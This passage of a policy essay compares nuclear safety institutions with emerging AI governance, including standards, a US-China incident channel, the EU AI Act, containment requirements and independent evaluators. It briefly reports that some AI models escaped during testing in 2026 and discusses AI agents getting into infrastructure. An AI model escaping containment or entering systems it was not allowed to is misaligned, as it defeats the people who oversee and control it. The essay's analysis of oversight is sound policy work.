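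Two papers suggest how to supply the missing authority. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government would license private bodies to write standards and check developers, and would review those licences periodically. These bodies would compete, so that they try different methods. INPO has no competitor, which avoids the risk that developers who can choose their reviewer might favour the most lenient one. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four ways of governing AI models in use. It rated self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest, because several technical checks mean little unless a trusted outsider vouches for them. An industry consortium with accredited laboratories and independent auditors could do better.

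### The parts and their nearest counterparts

By late 2026 most parts of the nuclear system had a rough counterpart for AI.

| Nuclear safety | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safety standards | Separate standards of governments, companies and technical bodies | No common text for auditors to use |
| Reports by the International Nuclear Safety Group | UN scientific panel; the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio leads | They cover the whole field, not one accident |
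| Review meetings of the Convention | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No duty to report or to answer questions |
| IRRS missions to regulators | Cooperation among government AI safety institutes | The institutes examine models, not one another |
| OSART and WANO reviews of plants | Outside evaluators with staff-level access to companies | No common yardstick or fixed cycle |
| INPO | Frontier Model Forum; White House accord | No shared insurer or licensing authority |
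| Early Notification Convention | US-China incident channel | Two countries, and no public definition of an incident |
| Euratom directives | EU AI Act | The Commission can act against companies directly |

The scientific reports are the most developed part. Governments commissioned the first through the AI summits that began in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it. The UN has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The panel called one of the 2026 escapes a clear warning of how people could lose control of AI. But it works mainly from existing research, so it depends on what companies disclose, just as the International Nuclear Safety Group depended on Soviet papers in 1986.

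The safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models. Belfield lists ten countries and the EU that agreed in 2024 to form a network of them, and the British and American institutes planned to test at least one model together. He thinks that if the institutes agree on the best way to run a test and their governments adopt it, the method will in effect be an international standard. Western Europe's nuclear regulators aligned their rules in much this way, without a treaty. But they had legal powers at home, while a safety institute may only be able to test and advise. China is not on Belfield's list, so a shared method would not cover one of the two leading countries in AI.

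Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that frontier developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. In principle, this goes further than anything in the nuclear system, where WANO and IAEA review teams usually leave within three weeks. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could notice problems it would rather not disclose, such as an internal warning that managers have put off studying. The evaluators' value depends on who appoints them, whether the company can end the arrangement after a critical finding, and what they may publish.

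Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). WANO cannot fine anyone either, but it decides when a review is due, who is on the team and what standards the team applies. Under the accord, an auditor would have to settle these questions with the company it audits, unless the companies agree on common terms.

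AI has nothing yet like the Convention's review meetings. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in May 2027, after an informal meeting of the General Assembly in December 2026. At the Dialogue, governments could copy the most useful part of the Convention without negotiating a treaty, by publishing written reports on how they oversee AI developers and answering one another's questions in writing. However, few countries have frontier AI developers, so most governments would have little of their own to report, a problem similar to the one Sweden's group had at the 2026 nuclear meeting.

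Some governments want more than a dialogue. According to IPS Journal, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Regroup Playbook describes a more cautious declaration led by the same two countries, which asked governments to build on existing UN bodies and explore whether a new one was needed. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is the White House's term for AI.)

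### Warning another government

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements two months after the summit still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

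The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The Early Notification Convention is weak because it leaves that kind of judgement to the state that would have to give the warning. A better trigger, as in Euratom's 1987 decision, would be something the other side could observe, or at least check later. For AI, the trigger might be a developer suspending a model because of a safety problem, or a model gaining access to a computer in the other country.

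Radioactivity crosses borders and monitors can often trace it, while a company whose systems an AI agent has entered may see only an ordinary hack. A state with a damaged reactor also seldom has to prove that it did not intend the accident. For AI, the channel would therefore also have to help governments reassure each other about intent. Christopher LaRoche noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

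After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of serious hacking and keep a register of significant incidents. They said the register should eventually be public. A public register would improve on the nuclear system, where much of the shared incident data stays among governments or operators. But companies may report fewer incidents if they expect the public to read about them, which is WANO's argument for secrecy.

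### The European layer

The EU's AI Act is the counterpart of the Euratom directives, but it gives the European Commission more enforcement power. Under the directives, the Commission can only take a government to court. Under the AI Act, it has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, require their withdrawal from the EU market and fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

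The Act is weaker in other respects. A nuclear regulator controls plants on its own territory, but most frontier developers train their models in the United States, where the Commission cannot stop a training run. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies offer in the EU, and the 2026 escapes happened during testing, before release. It is too early to tell whether the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the Commission, told Reuters that it was sufficient.

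### Regulators and agreed standards

Several conditions helped the nuclear arrangements that changed behaviour. One was a national regulator that could act on the findings, as in the European stress tests.

This condition holds only in part for AI. The EU has binding rules and California has its own law, but the American federal process is voluntary. Even so, in June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone for 18 days. The order showed that a government can take a model out of service, but it raised questions about the evidence behind it and how it could be reviewed. A licensing system would settle such questions beforehand.

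Belfield argues that governments need not wait for mature regulators before cooperating on AI safety. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, the first full-scale power plants were only just being built and countries were still working out their own rules. A sceptic can answer that international reviews of regulators began in earnest only once there were experienced regulators to review.

The second condition, agreed technical standards, has mostly not been met. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Regroup Playbook points out that auditors want to check models against a recognised international benchmark, but none exists. Advocates reply that testing will produce the missing evidence, and that governments need not speculate about dangers they can measure.

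Containment looks like the best place to start. Engineers already know how to cut a computer off from outside networks, which is how the 400 scientists want new frontier models to be kept at first. Governments could agree on that without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. An agreed standard can still be wrong, as the approved flood level at Fukushima Daiichi was.

### Speed and the number of developers

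Reactors change so slowly that a WANO team returning after four years still finds the same plant. An AI developer may have replaced its main model several times by then. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls testing before release "a moving target", and Hatz found that the speed of AI development was among the most common objections to an IAEA for AI. The IAEA's drafting procedure would be far too slow for AI standards.

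The best reply is to write rules for the developer instead of the model. Requirements to contain models under test, report incidents and let staff raise concerns would not go out of date with each release, and reviewers could visit every few months. Regroup Playbook makes a similar argument from aviation, whose rules have lasted from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. The example supports flexible rules, but aviation had decades to make that change. Reviews of management can also miss technical faults, as WANO's visits to TEPCO showed.

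AI has fewer operators to oversee than nuclear power. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies, far fewer than WANO's members. Fewer companies also make the equipment: many steps in making advanced chips have one to three manufacturers, while each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59. A few inspectors could cover all frontier AI development, which was never possible for more than 400 reactors.

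Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their force if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed frontier AI's need for huge amounts of computing power. Sceptics add that a finished model is a file, which nobody can recall once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it. Even a perfect review of ten companies would not cover the people who later run copies. A reactor's operator, by contrast, stays responsible for the dangerous material until the plant is gone.

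### Secrets and shared losses

Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers across borders, so a Spanish engineer can tell a Korean one about a broken valve with little commercial risk. AI developers compete worldwide, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. A WANO-style peer review team would consist of people from rival companies. The problem is worse between governments, since the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead in AI.

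Hatz summarises a study in which Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because explaining a safety device could reveal sensitive information about the system it protected. Some AI safety methods, such as isolating a model during a test, may be simple enough to share without that trust, but others require access to the model itself.

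Advocates answer that independent evaluators could see more than a rival's staff because they are not competitors, and that technical checks might confirm how a company uses its chips without showing what it is computing. Neither would reproduce the frank conversations between people who do the same job, which WANO regards as its main advantage. But both would avoid WANO's main weakness, which is that everyone who reads its reports has a reason to protect the industry.

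The last condition is that one operator's accident hurts all the others. American law reinforces this by requiring every reactor licensee to pay into a common fund after a major accident, as Reddy explains, so each has a financial interest in how the others run their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers share a similar risk to their reputations, because one catastrophe could turn an already wary public against them all.

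A catastrophe at one AI company would plausibly hurt its rivals too, but a smaller failure is less likely to. A customer who loses confidence in one company's model can switch to another's, so a rival may gain from the accident. Governments could make developers share the loss by requiring them to insure one another, as reactor licensees do. Such a law would need a regulator to enforce it, as the nuclear industry's newcomers show. Camacho reported that Aalo Atomics, one of the reactor start-ups that had not committed to INPO, thought it too early to do so before it knew how the NRC would oversee reactors like its own.
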